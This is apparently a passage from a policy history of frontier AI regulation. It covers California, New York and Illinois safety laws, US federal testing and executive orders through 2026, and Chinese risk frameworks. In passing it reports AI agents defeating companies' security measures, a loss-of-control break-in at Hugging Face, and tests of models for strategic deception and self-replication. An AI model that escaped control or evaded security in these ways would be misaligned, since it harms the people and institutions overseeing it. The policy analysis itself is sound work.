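New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill than SB 53 in June 2025. State senator Andrew Gounardes and assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored it as the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The bill prohibited developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, as SB 1047 had, and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

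Technology companies lobbied against the bill, and Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing almost all of it with California's text. Legislators resisted, and the two sides reached a compromise in which Hochul would sign the bill and the legislature would amend it afterwards. She signed it on 19 December, days after President Trump had ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

The amendments removed the ban on deploying dangerous models and reduced the penalties to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days in California, and created an office to oversee the law. It also requires developers to describe their safeguards "in detail", whereas California requires them to describe only their "approach". OpenAI and Anthropic said they supported the law, but a political fund backed by OpenAI's president and the investment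 firm Andreessen Horowitz said it would try to defeat Bores in an election.

### The audit requirement in Illinois

Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as modelled in significant part on the Californian and New York laws. The Senate passed it 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to the blog anintent, which cites NBC News. Governor JB Pritzker said he signed it because Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass similar legislation (WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026)).

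Illinois restored one of the requirements that California had dropped. From 2028, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the company complies with its own published standards, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains. The audit can therefore reveal that a company is ignoring its framework, but it doesn't test whether the framework is strict enough.

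| | SB 1047, California (vetoed 2024) | SB 53, California (2025) | RAISE Act, New York (as amended) | SB 315, Illinois (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | over 10^26 operations | over 10^26 operations | frontier models, with a scope much like California's |
| Developers covered | anyone who trains such a model | full duties above $500 million in annual revenue, lighter ones below | above $500 million | audit duty above $500 million |
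| Safety framework | a protocol that meets a legal standard | publish and follow the company's own | the same, but "in detail" | publish the company's own, from 2028 |
| Testing | assess the model before release | explain the company's method and summarise results | much like California | much like California |
| Duty to withhold a dangerous model | yes | no | no, removed by amendment | no |
| Independent audits | yearly, from 2026 | none | none | yearly, from 2028 |
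| Incident reports | within 72 hours | within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in danger | required |
| Liability | state can sue over harm or imminent danger | state can penalise breaches of the law's own duties | the same, with no private right to sue | state Attorney General alone enforces the law |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

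Lawyers disagree about how well the three laws fit together. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, warn of an emerging patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the laws a de facto national standard because developers will offer the same models everywhere. The second view seems more accurate, since DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds the laws very similar apart from Illinois's audit requirement. Illinois lawmakers estimated that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026).

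### Which parts of the RSP became law

Accountability is the best preserved of ARC Evals' five components. SB 53 requires a company to publish any material change to its framework, with its reasons, within 30 days. The company also faces penalties for breaking its own rules or making misleading statements about them, whereas voluntary RSPs had no such enforcement.

SB 53 requires a company to explain its thresholds, safeguards and evaluations, but doesn't specify where the thresholds should be or how good the safeguards must be. It also leaves out the commitment to pause, so a framework without any conditions for halting development, like those of Amazon and xAI in 2025, can satisfy it.

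In its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic warned that without such a law, competition could lead developers to "dial back their own safety and disclosure programs". SB 53 took effect in 2026, and that February Anthropic revised its own policy to drop its promise to pause even if other developers didn't. The law allowed this because it only requires a company to publish and justify such a change.

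Requiring companies to follow their own frameworks also gives them a reason to keep those frameworks vague, because the Attorney General can enforce a precise promise more easily than a statement that the company "may consider" a safeguard. The Illinois audit could strengthen this incentive, since auditors can also check firm commitments more easily. New York's requirement for detail may weaken it, if the state's new office insists on detail.

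The penalties are also small for companies of this size. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any large developer that SB 53 covers. SB 1047's maximum penalty for a first offence would have been at least $10 million, even for the cheapest model it covered.

### California after the incidents of 2026

In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. AB 1405, by Bauer-Kahan, sets rules on auditors' independence and requires anyone who audits compliance with California's AI laws to register with the state from 2029. SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, creates a voluntary tier of "independent verification organisations" that must prove their expertise to the state. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that neither law requires developers to have an audit. A developer that has one may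 be able to use it in its defence if sued over harm from its model.

McNerney said that SB 813 formalised one of the main recommendations of the governor's experts, according to La Nación's *Oficial y confirmado*. Bauer-Kahan told CBS News that industry couldn't "grade its own homework" (*California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). The British taskforce had used almost the same phrase three years earlier, but she had been pressing for compulsory audits since her committee amended SB 1047.

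By then the break-in at Hugging Face had exposed a gap in SB 53. A loss of control over a model is reportable under the law only if it causes death or bodily injury. The break-in hurt nobody, so it probably fell outside that category. The legislature had narrowed several incident categories in 2025 to win over opponents.

On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes to the law by 16 November. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites AI agents that defeated companies' security measures and apparent attempts to use AI to make bioweapons. TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* lists four proposals for the agencies to study:

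- placing independent verifiers inside the companies that develop frontier models;
- having such verifiers check the companies' frameworks and risk assessments;
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with regular independent tests;
- adding loss-of-control incidents such as the Hugging Face attack to those that companies must report.

Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) pointed out that the kill switch came from SB 1047. Newsom had the same advice available when he vetoed that bill, so the incidents and the public alarm about them are the most likely reason he changed his mind. He has not brought back the bill's ban on releasing dangerous models.

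Newsroom America's *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026) names four advisers on these proposals. Gillian Hadfield co-wrote the July 2023 paper on frontier AI with 23 others. Alondra Nelson was acting head of the White House science office while it was drawing up its "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights", which mainly concerns discrimination, privacy and other present-day harms. The other two are Jason Goldman, a former technology executive, and Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who advised the American AI safety institute.

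### Persuasion or a surviving frame

The case that the network influenced state law through persuasion begins with the defeat of SB 1047. The network's allies put this ambitious bill before the legislature, opponents attacked it in public for months, and the governor vetoed it. He then appointed a group led partly by one of the bill's critics. The group still recommended disclosure, independent evaluation and incident reports. SB 53 won support from more unions than SB 1047 had, and from children's groups that had taken no recorded position on the earlier bill. Two more states then adopted similar laws, and Illinois added audits that California's legislature had refused to require. The community's groups never had the power to impose any of this, and they failed to secure a duty to withhold dangerous models in either California or New York.

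The laws spread partly through imitation, since Hochul wanted to use California's text almost unchanged. But New York's legislators fought over reporting deadlines and the level of detail, which suggests they cared how the law would work.

Someone who suspects agenda control could argue that the defeat of SB 1047 changed little. Newsom had objected that the bill covered only the largest models and ignored how people used them, but SB 53 does both. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and covers even fewer developers in full. The working group's subject was frontier models from the start, so its members advised on how to regulate them, not on whether another category would be better. In 2024 the California Chamber of Commerce complained that the state was regulating technology instead of "its high-risk applications". A year later, the Chamber and its allies were asking for "a risk-based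 framework for all frontier models" and warning that small developers might cause catastrophic harm. They no longer contested the category, though they may have adopted this language only as a tactic.

Opponents, governors and ordinary legislators shaped how strict the laws are by openly contesting which duties survived, often against the wishes of the bills' sponsors. They had less influence on the laws' form, which came largely from material that the AI safety community and the companies had prepared: a compute threshold, a short list of catastrophic risks and a framework written by the developer.

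California also acted on the rival concerns, however, so this was not agenda control in the full sense. In the same period, the state passed laws on deepfakes, children's safety and automated decisions. On 30 September 2026, Newsom signed others that ban employers from relying on AI to decide to fire someone and from using workers' biometric data to predict their emotions, as CBS News reported in *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks*. Those laws regulate uses of AI, which is the approach Newsom had called for in 2024.

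## The United States federal government since 2025

While the states were legislating, the federal government abandoned much of the AI policy it had begun. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reported that President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 within hours of taking office in January 2025, which ended the reporting requirement for developers. By September 2026, members of his administration were attacking effective altruism by name. If the founding network's ideas had depended on its allies in government, they would likely have lapsed in these years.

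### A new name and a shorter list of risks

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that censorship and regulation had been used "under the guise of national security", but he kept the institute's main work. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand* lists the centre's tasks, which include making voluntary agreements with developers and testing models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* describes the centre's primary role as "more or less the same".

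Lutnick also gave CAISI the new tasks of looking for backdoors and foreign influence in rival countries' systems and resisting "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. His list didn't include self-replication or loss of control, and the word "demonstrable" seems to exclude dangers that only future models would pose.

Lutnick kept the institute when he could have closed it. This is only weak evidence that the AI safety community's arguments persuaded the administration, because keeping a small body that tests models by agreement with their developers took little effort.

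Serena Oduro of the research institute Data & Society criticised the new mission in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (Oduro, 2025). She objected that CAISI would serve industry and lose the old institute's commitment to working with academics and civil society. But she also described how addressing discrimination had become a lower priority at the institute before Trump's officials arrived. At a workshop in November 2023, when the Biden administration was setting up the institute, officials proposed a working group on "Society and Technology". Oduro asked them to consider bias and discrimination in all the groups. They didn't, and the Society and Technology group later became one on "Safety & Security".

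The administration also tried to stop states from regulating AI. Congress had not passed a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, and in December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365 against such laws, arguing that a patchwork of rules could stifle the industry. The Justice Department has a litigation task force to challenge these laws, according to Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026). Illinois still passed its audit requirement seven months after the order.

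### Mythos and the postponed order

The administration's hands-off approach came under strain in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos and began releasing it gradually. White House officials realised that people could use the model to launch cyberattacks. One senior official called it a "red flashing light" and described days of round-the-clock calls, according to *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times.

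Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried that AI-led attacks could severely disrupt the banking system. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, wanted model evaluations to give more weight to security. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, often sided with them. Bessent's and Cairncross's concerns came from their jobs and did not depend on a theory about misaligned AI. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) made the same practical case in a briefing sheet, writing that models could find unknown vulnerabilities, write working exploits and carry out complex operations "with minimal human input".

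"Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks" (Shevlane et al., 2023) had put nearly the same abilities first on its list of dangerous capabilities, but by 2026 officials could point to a model that had them.

An AI model led the White House to take testing seriously, but in the same season the White House removed an experienced AI researcher from CAISI, its testing centre. The researcher, who had previously worked at Anthropic, had led CAISI for only a few days when the White House abruptly asked him to resign in April. Some officials attributed this to the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, another Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times.

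By May, a White House team had spent months negotiating an executive order on testing and had consulted industry executives. Trump called off the signing ceremony at the last minute. SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) quotes him telling reporters, "I didn't like certain aspects of it." Wiles told others that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI, had talked Trump out of signing in a late call. Wiles and Bessent then urged Trump to reconsider, and he signed a scaled-back version on 2 June.

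Accounts differ on how much slimmer the signed order was than the May draft. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) calls the two "nearly identical". *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, identifies two notable differences. The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer shared it with other trusted partners, and the signed order gives it 30. Some industry officials had wanted 14. The signed order also adds the commerce secretary to the officials the organisers must consult. On BGR's reading, the dispute within the White House was mostly about how long a voluntary review should last.

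### What Executive Order 14409 covers

The signed text of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) deals with one kind of danger, "advanced cyber capabilities". It gives the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process and set the threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

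The threshold is based on capability rather than compute, so in principle it could cover a small model that is unusually good at hacking. But because the process is classified, outsiders can't tell where the threshold lies or whether the tests are any good.

The same agencies must design a framework that developers can choose to join. A developer that joins can do three things:

- ask the government whether a model under development is covered;
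- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners;
- help the government choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does, although Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* describes them as 30 days "before deployment".

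A developer whose model crosses the threshold faces no further requirement, such as adding safeguards or delaying the release, and doesn't have to take part at all. One clause states that the section doesn't authorise any mandatory licensing or "preclearance". Companies may feel less free in practice. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI politics, described American policy that summer as "a licensing regime by executive fiat" that was draconian at times and lax at others (Leicht, in *The Flood*).

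| | Shevlane and colleagues, May 2023 | CAISI's tasks, June 2025 | Executive Order 14409, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities tested | nine, as well as the model's propensity to cause harm | cyber, biological and chemical risks, among others | cyber only |
| Models | frontier models, from before training until after release | American and foreign systems | models above a classified threshold |
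| Testers | developers, outside researchers and independent auditors | CAISI, in coordination with other agencies | security agencies, with the NSA director deciding which models are covered |
| Who learns the results | outsiders, throughout the model's life | the public, until June 2026 | developers and researchers "as appropriate" |
| Consequence of a worrying result | change, pause or withhold the model | none required | none required |

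The order also treats a dangerous capability as useful. Shevlane and colleagues wanted proof of danger to be a reason to slow a model down. Trump's officials want to get the same model to defenders sooner, and they name rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as possible users. The Treasury must also set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches. Giving defenders early access makes sense for cyber capabilities, because a model that finds a flaw can help fix it. It would be a poor way to handle a model that helps people make pathogens, because a hospital can't protect its patients from a pathogen with a software patch.

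### CAISI loses its public role

The order doesn't mention CAISI. It refers to CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), only as the body through which the commerce secretary is to be consulted. Some officials thought Trump had told a new group to do what CAISI was already doing.

Within about a week, Cairncross and others told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while they carried out the order. The White House had already made CAISI take down a May announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. A national security memo from early June named security officials, but not CAISI, in its section on AI threats. CAISI continued to test models internally.

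OpenAI discussed CAISI's importance with administration officials and publicly called for it to be given more resources and responsibilities. A company that wants to sell its models has good reason to prefer a civilian tester it knows to a security agency that might find a model too risky to release. Sacks warned that an overzealous testing process could slow deployment no matter who ran it.

In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser (CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

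By November the centre had no permanent director, had lost staff and still wasn't publishing, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. Its budget was $10 million a year, the same as in 2024 and about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials told AP that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared the White House would soften findings to please the industry, while others thought being closer to the president might bring the centre more money.

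After Trump decided that artificial intelligence should be called "super intelligence", CAISI changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On 30 September NIST edited the web page about its AI work, which dates from 2017 and is now titled *Super intelligence*.

### The memo and the accord

After the break-in at Hugging Face in July, White House officials began to worry about models that nobody controlled as well as models in the wrong hands. Wiles, Bessent and others met almost daily to discuss possible guardrails. They extended their discussions to biological weapons, and health department officials sometimes attended.

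Demis Hassabis of Google proposed an industry-funded body to set standards, modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Musk each told Trump that they disliked the plan, partly because it might concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Trump didn't go ahead with it. Vice President JD Vance was suspicious because AI companies "begging the government to regulate them" looked to him like "a bit of a Trojan horse".

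In mid-September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Trump replied that the only guardrail AI needed was a "strong and smart" president. *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) reported that the administration was also casting followers of effective altruism as the enemy. Official Defense Department accounts posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", according to Yáñez-Richards of the Spanish news agency EFE.

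That month a memo attacking effective altruism circulated inside the White House. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that it was written by a political adviser to Trump who doesn't work at the White House, so it wasn't a statement of government policy. The adviser wrote that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "shrimp over families", and presented Amodei as one of the network's builders. Amodei denies being a member of the movement. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reported that critics of the campaign called it a distraction from growing public concern about AI.

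Days after the memo became public, Trump invited the companies to lunch. On 29 September, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary 308-word accord, which Trump called "almost a constitution". The companies promised to follow safety protocols and set up internal teams to monitor their progress. They also agreed to keep their tools from hacking "in unintended ways" and to work with "independent auditors" who would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

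The companies had promised the Biden administration more in 2023, including testing on specific subjects and public reports on new models. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute told AP that the new accord had no such guidelines. David Robinson, who had recently resigned from OpenAI's safety team, said the accord was "no substitute for hard law". The White House didn't explain how it would check whether the companies were complying.

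Unlike Lutnick's task list and the June order, the accord addresses whether a system does what its designers intended. This is close to what Shevlane and colleagues called an alignment evaluation, the part of their proposal that governments had mostly not adopted. The wording is loose enough to cover ordinary product faults, but the promise about unintended hacking can only refer to incidents like the one at Hugging Face. A version of the AI safety community's most distinctive worry thus appeared in a document that Trump promoted, five days after the press reported a memo mocking that community.

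In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. Its other leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office.

### The bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June, two days after Trump signed his order. The draft would have required audits of the leading developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Leicht describes it as a federal version of the most ambitious state laws, with better enforcement and more money for CAISI. In return, the industry would get a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development.

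House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and prominent AI safety groups opposed it too. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported one group's complaint that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". Another group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ran advertisements against Trahan that attacked the freeze on state laws and did not mention the safety measures.

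Leicht, who liked the draft, thinks the groups were betting that they would get a better deal later, as the public grew more worried. In his view, they had also bet on their alliance with unions, child safety groups and populists against a moratorium on state laws, and most of those allies would never accept a freeze in exchange for rules on frontier models. He thinks this discouraged politicians from proposing compromises. The community's own organisations were trying to stop a federal bill into which two legislators had written many of the community's ideas.

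On 23 July the frontier provisions returned as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and transparency reports (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). Developers would also have to report incidents and keep assessing their models' safety. If a model posed "an imminent catastrophic risk", the commerce secretary could suspend its development, release or internal use, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). None of the three state laws gives an official that power. The suspension resembles the pause that ARC Evals had wanted companies to promise, except that the government would decide when to impose it.

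The Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. By then the bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties. Trahan was rewriting it and might go ahead without Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to her changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also require disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which developers let AI do most of the work of building new models. On the central issue of state laws, the safety groups' decision to wait seems to have been right so far.

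The Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported that Obernolte wanted to pass the summer's legislation before the new Congress met on 3 January 2027. The legislation would write CAISI into law and give it $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, ten times its current budget.

Neither version had become law by the start of December. A bill needs 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so the Democrats will need at least four Republicans, and eleven to override a veto. The administration has opposed binding safety mandates. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* expects hearings and narrow measures first, though it lists the FRONTIER Act among the bipartisan bills that the 60-vote rule favours.

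Members of Congress have also proposed much stronger measures. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a new agency exists to protect the public. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Commerce Committee, wants enforceable standards from NIST and independent audits before release. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won a seat in the House and plans to pursue federal rules on catastrophic risk.

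### New carriers or an inherited frame

The revival of testing in 2026 fits the persuasion explanation well. The officials responsible belonged to a government that had repealed Biden's order and dismissed a CAISI director with ties to Anthropic. Such ties were a handicap in this White House, so they can't be a simple explanation for the revival. Bessent and Cairncross also took an interest in the details, and the White House debated periods of 14, 30 or 90 days. By Shipan and Volden's rough test, this attention to detail suggests that officials were not only imitating others.

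Events seem to explain much of the timing. Mythos alarmed officials about cyberattacks, and the Hugging Face break-in alarmed them about control. They took up each danger once it had become concrete, as we would expect if they were responding to a need. But Mythos can't explain everything, because the White House team had been negotiating for months by the time Trump postponed the order in May, and the Journal attributes only part of the shift to the model.

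The origin of Mythos supports the view that the government inherited its frame. The model's developer has closer links to the founding network than any other large AI company, and chose to release the model gradually. Officials probably got much of their first information about the danger from this company, which had been testing for such dangers since 2023. They also had an existing arrangement to copy. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft had all submitted models to CAISI for voluntary security testing before the order. The ideas of a "frontier model", a capability threshold and government access before release were already established, so an official who asked in April 2026 what could be done about Mythos would soon have heard of them.

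But agenda control also requires shutting out other options, and here those options got a very good hearing. Sacks argued that existing laws on product liability and fraud were largely sufficient. He, Zuckerberg and Huang could reach the president directly, and Trump sided with them more often than with his own staff. Officials did ignore discrimination, as the British government had at Bletchley. The founding network is hardly to blame for that, because the administration was cutting back its enforcement of discrimination law anyway.

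The network also failed to protect what its members had most wanted from testing. METR's founders wanted outsiders to be able to check the results, and Shevlane and colleagues wanted the results to affect decisions about training and release. Trump's officials classified the benchmarks, stopped the public reports and attached no consequences to the threshold. They kept the basic idea that a government should find out what a model can do before many people have it. The NSA might well have reached that idea on its own, since finding weaknesses in software is part of its work. The earlier proposals more plausibly explain how quickly officials settled on a threshold and a period of early access.

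More organisations have begun to use the community's concepts. In November the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, renamed its AI programme "Super Intelligence Policy". In *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*, Samuel Hammond called the prospect of AI automating its own research "an urgent question of national readiness". Governments left this capability off their lists of dangerous capabilities in 2023, but Trahan's draft now includes it. The programme's new name follows the president's vocabulary, so the choice may reflect politics as well as conviction.

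Members of the founding network are meanwhile preparing for the next chance to influence policy. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that grew out of effective altruism, says the Hugging Face break-in and an Anthropic researcher's public resignation did more than anything else to build support in Congress. In *The Congress that could decide AI*, he urges his audience to get money for CAISSI into a spending bill that Trump would find hard to veto, and to draft good legislation now, before another shock makes legislators look for bills.

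## Chinese frameworks for frontier AI risk

People from the AI safety community have advised the British government and helped draft the European code of practice. They have no comparable access to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main regulator of the internet and AI, so their ideas reached China through publications, conferences and Chinese organisations that work with foreign researchers. The ideas have strongly influenced Chinese researchers but have had much less effect on binding rules.

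### The Shanghai framework

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, published the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. They meant it as an example for developers to follow (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*).

The framework has two kinds of threshold. Red lines are unacceptable outcomes, and yellow lines are early warnings that a model is getting close to a red line. A model below the yellow lines is in the green zone and needs only standard precautions. In the yellow zone it needs stronger safeguards and specific authorisation, and in the red zone its developer should restrict further development and use.

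Version 2.0, from July 2026, has red lines for cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, large-scale persuasion and loss of control. These are nearly the same as the compulsory risks in the European code. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its thresholds in 2025, but Chinese institutions had a domestic reason to keep it. The Chinese government already regulates AI services according to their ability to influence public opinion.

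Models below the yellow line need only basic testing, and those above it need stricter checks. The line draws partly on Anthropic's work. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), a paper behind the laboratory's approach, presents the line as a way to "complement and extend" frameworks such as Anthropic's responsible scaling policy. The angle in the title stands for safety and capability advancing together.

The framework's biological threshold has a close counterpart in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*:

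| | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, July 2025 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents" | meaningful help for novices in creating a known biological or chemical threat |
| Early warning | public tests, including WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench | the company's own choice of tests, each with a score set in advance |
| First response | more protection and oversight near a yellow line | safeguards before release at "High" |
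| Strongest response | possible limits on development or release at a red line | no further development at "Critical" until the company has specified safeguards |
| Who has promised to follow it | nobody, because it is a recommendation | OpenAI, for its own models |

Both thresholds address the danger that a model will make biological weapons accessible to more people. But the Chinese framework's red lines describe outcomes in the world, while OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model can do, so the yellow line is the closer equivalent of "High". The Chinese framework's tests are public, so outsiders can repeat them. Both tests named in the table are American, and the head of the Center for AI Safety helped create WMDP-Bio. The two tests measure a model's knowledge of biology and its research skills, which is not enough to show that a novice could make a weapon with its help.

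### Test results

Shanghai AI Laboratory's first test report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), covered seven areas of risk and found that no model had crossed a red line. None had crossed the yellow line for cyberattack or uncontrolled AI research, but most had crossed it for persuasion. The report acknowledged that limits in its methods might have affected the results.

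In an updated edition, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) assessed cyberattack, persuasion, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. OpenAI had by then moved deception and self-replication to its list of subjects for further study. On these two subjects, the laboratory therefore stayed closer than OpenAI to what the AI safety community had asked for in 2023, rather than just copying the companies' priorities.

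Other Chinese groups run similar tests. At launch, Concordia AI's monitoring platform tracked models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, for cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. Its announcement, *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, says that developers' assessments of their own models lack common standards and independent checks. By August 2026 the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance has its own set of tests, *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026).

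Chinese developers have disclosed much less. Zhang and colleagues cite a Concordia AI survey in which only three of 13 developers had published risk evaluation results. DeepSeek reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack but did not publish the results.

### Thresholds for open models

Chinese companies let anyone download the weights of many of their best models. Western frameworks mostly assume that a developer can monitor users, block some of them and withdraw a model that proves dangerous. A developer can do none of these things once the weights are public.

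In November 2026 Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI proposed a framework adapted to open-weight models, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). Anyone with a model's weights can train away its refusals, sometimes with only a few examples. The paper therefore proposes that developers test what a well-resourced attacker could turn the model into, rather than the version they plan to release. It also proposes that an open model count as crossing a threshold at a lower level of measured ability than a closed one.

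The threshold also depends on how well society can defend itself. For example, the same biological ability does less harm if DNA suppliers have to screen orders. Tse and colleagues recommend open release for models in the green zone, gradual or restricted release in the yellow zone, and no release in the red zone.

Z.AI had tried something like this in August 2026 with its model GLM-5.3. Citing the danger of misuse, the company first gave the model to vetted security partners, then offered it more widely through its own service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. The company, then called Zhipu, had promised in Seoul to publish its own framework. The new document doesn't clearly fulfill that promise, because it recommends practices to the whole industry without committing Z.AI to any threshold.

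The adaptation has two weak points. First, Tse and colleagues leave out loss of control because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. But they also stress that nobody can recall weights once they are published, which would matter a great deal if a model began copying itself. Second, they suggest lighter checks for models well below the frontier. This suits Chinese companies, whose models usually trail the best American ones, but a model a few months behind may still be past a threshold that the leading models crossed earlier. They do warn that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases.

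### Company promises and national rules

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Baidu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance, signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments under a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to assess models before release, keep testing them afterwards, including with red teams, and fix vulnerabilities promptly. These promises resemble the White House commitments of 2023 more than an RSP, because they cover testing and repair rather than thresholds.

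A revised version in July 2025 asked companies to assess the misuse of AI "in frontier fields". Five new companies signed it, but AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that DeepSeek was missing from this second round. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which convened the session, had launched in Paris that February. It describes itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes, though it is a network of existing institutions.

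The government's main statement on these risks is the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, and the national computer emergency centre published the first version in September 2024 and version 2.0 a year later. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that the CAC guided the work and that research laboratories contributed to it. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025) adds that leading companies took part.

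Version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework covers the spread of biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons, and makes preventing loss of control one of its principles. It sets five risk levels, from low to extremely serious. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a system's level depends on where people use it, how widely they use it and how intelligent it is. Capability is therefore one of three factors, whereas in Western frameworks it usually determines which safeguards are required.

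Most of these documents bind nobody:

| Document | Legal force | Treatment of frontier risk |
|---|---|---|
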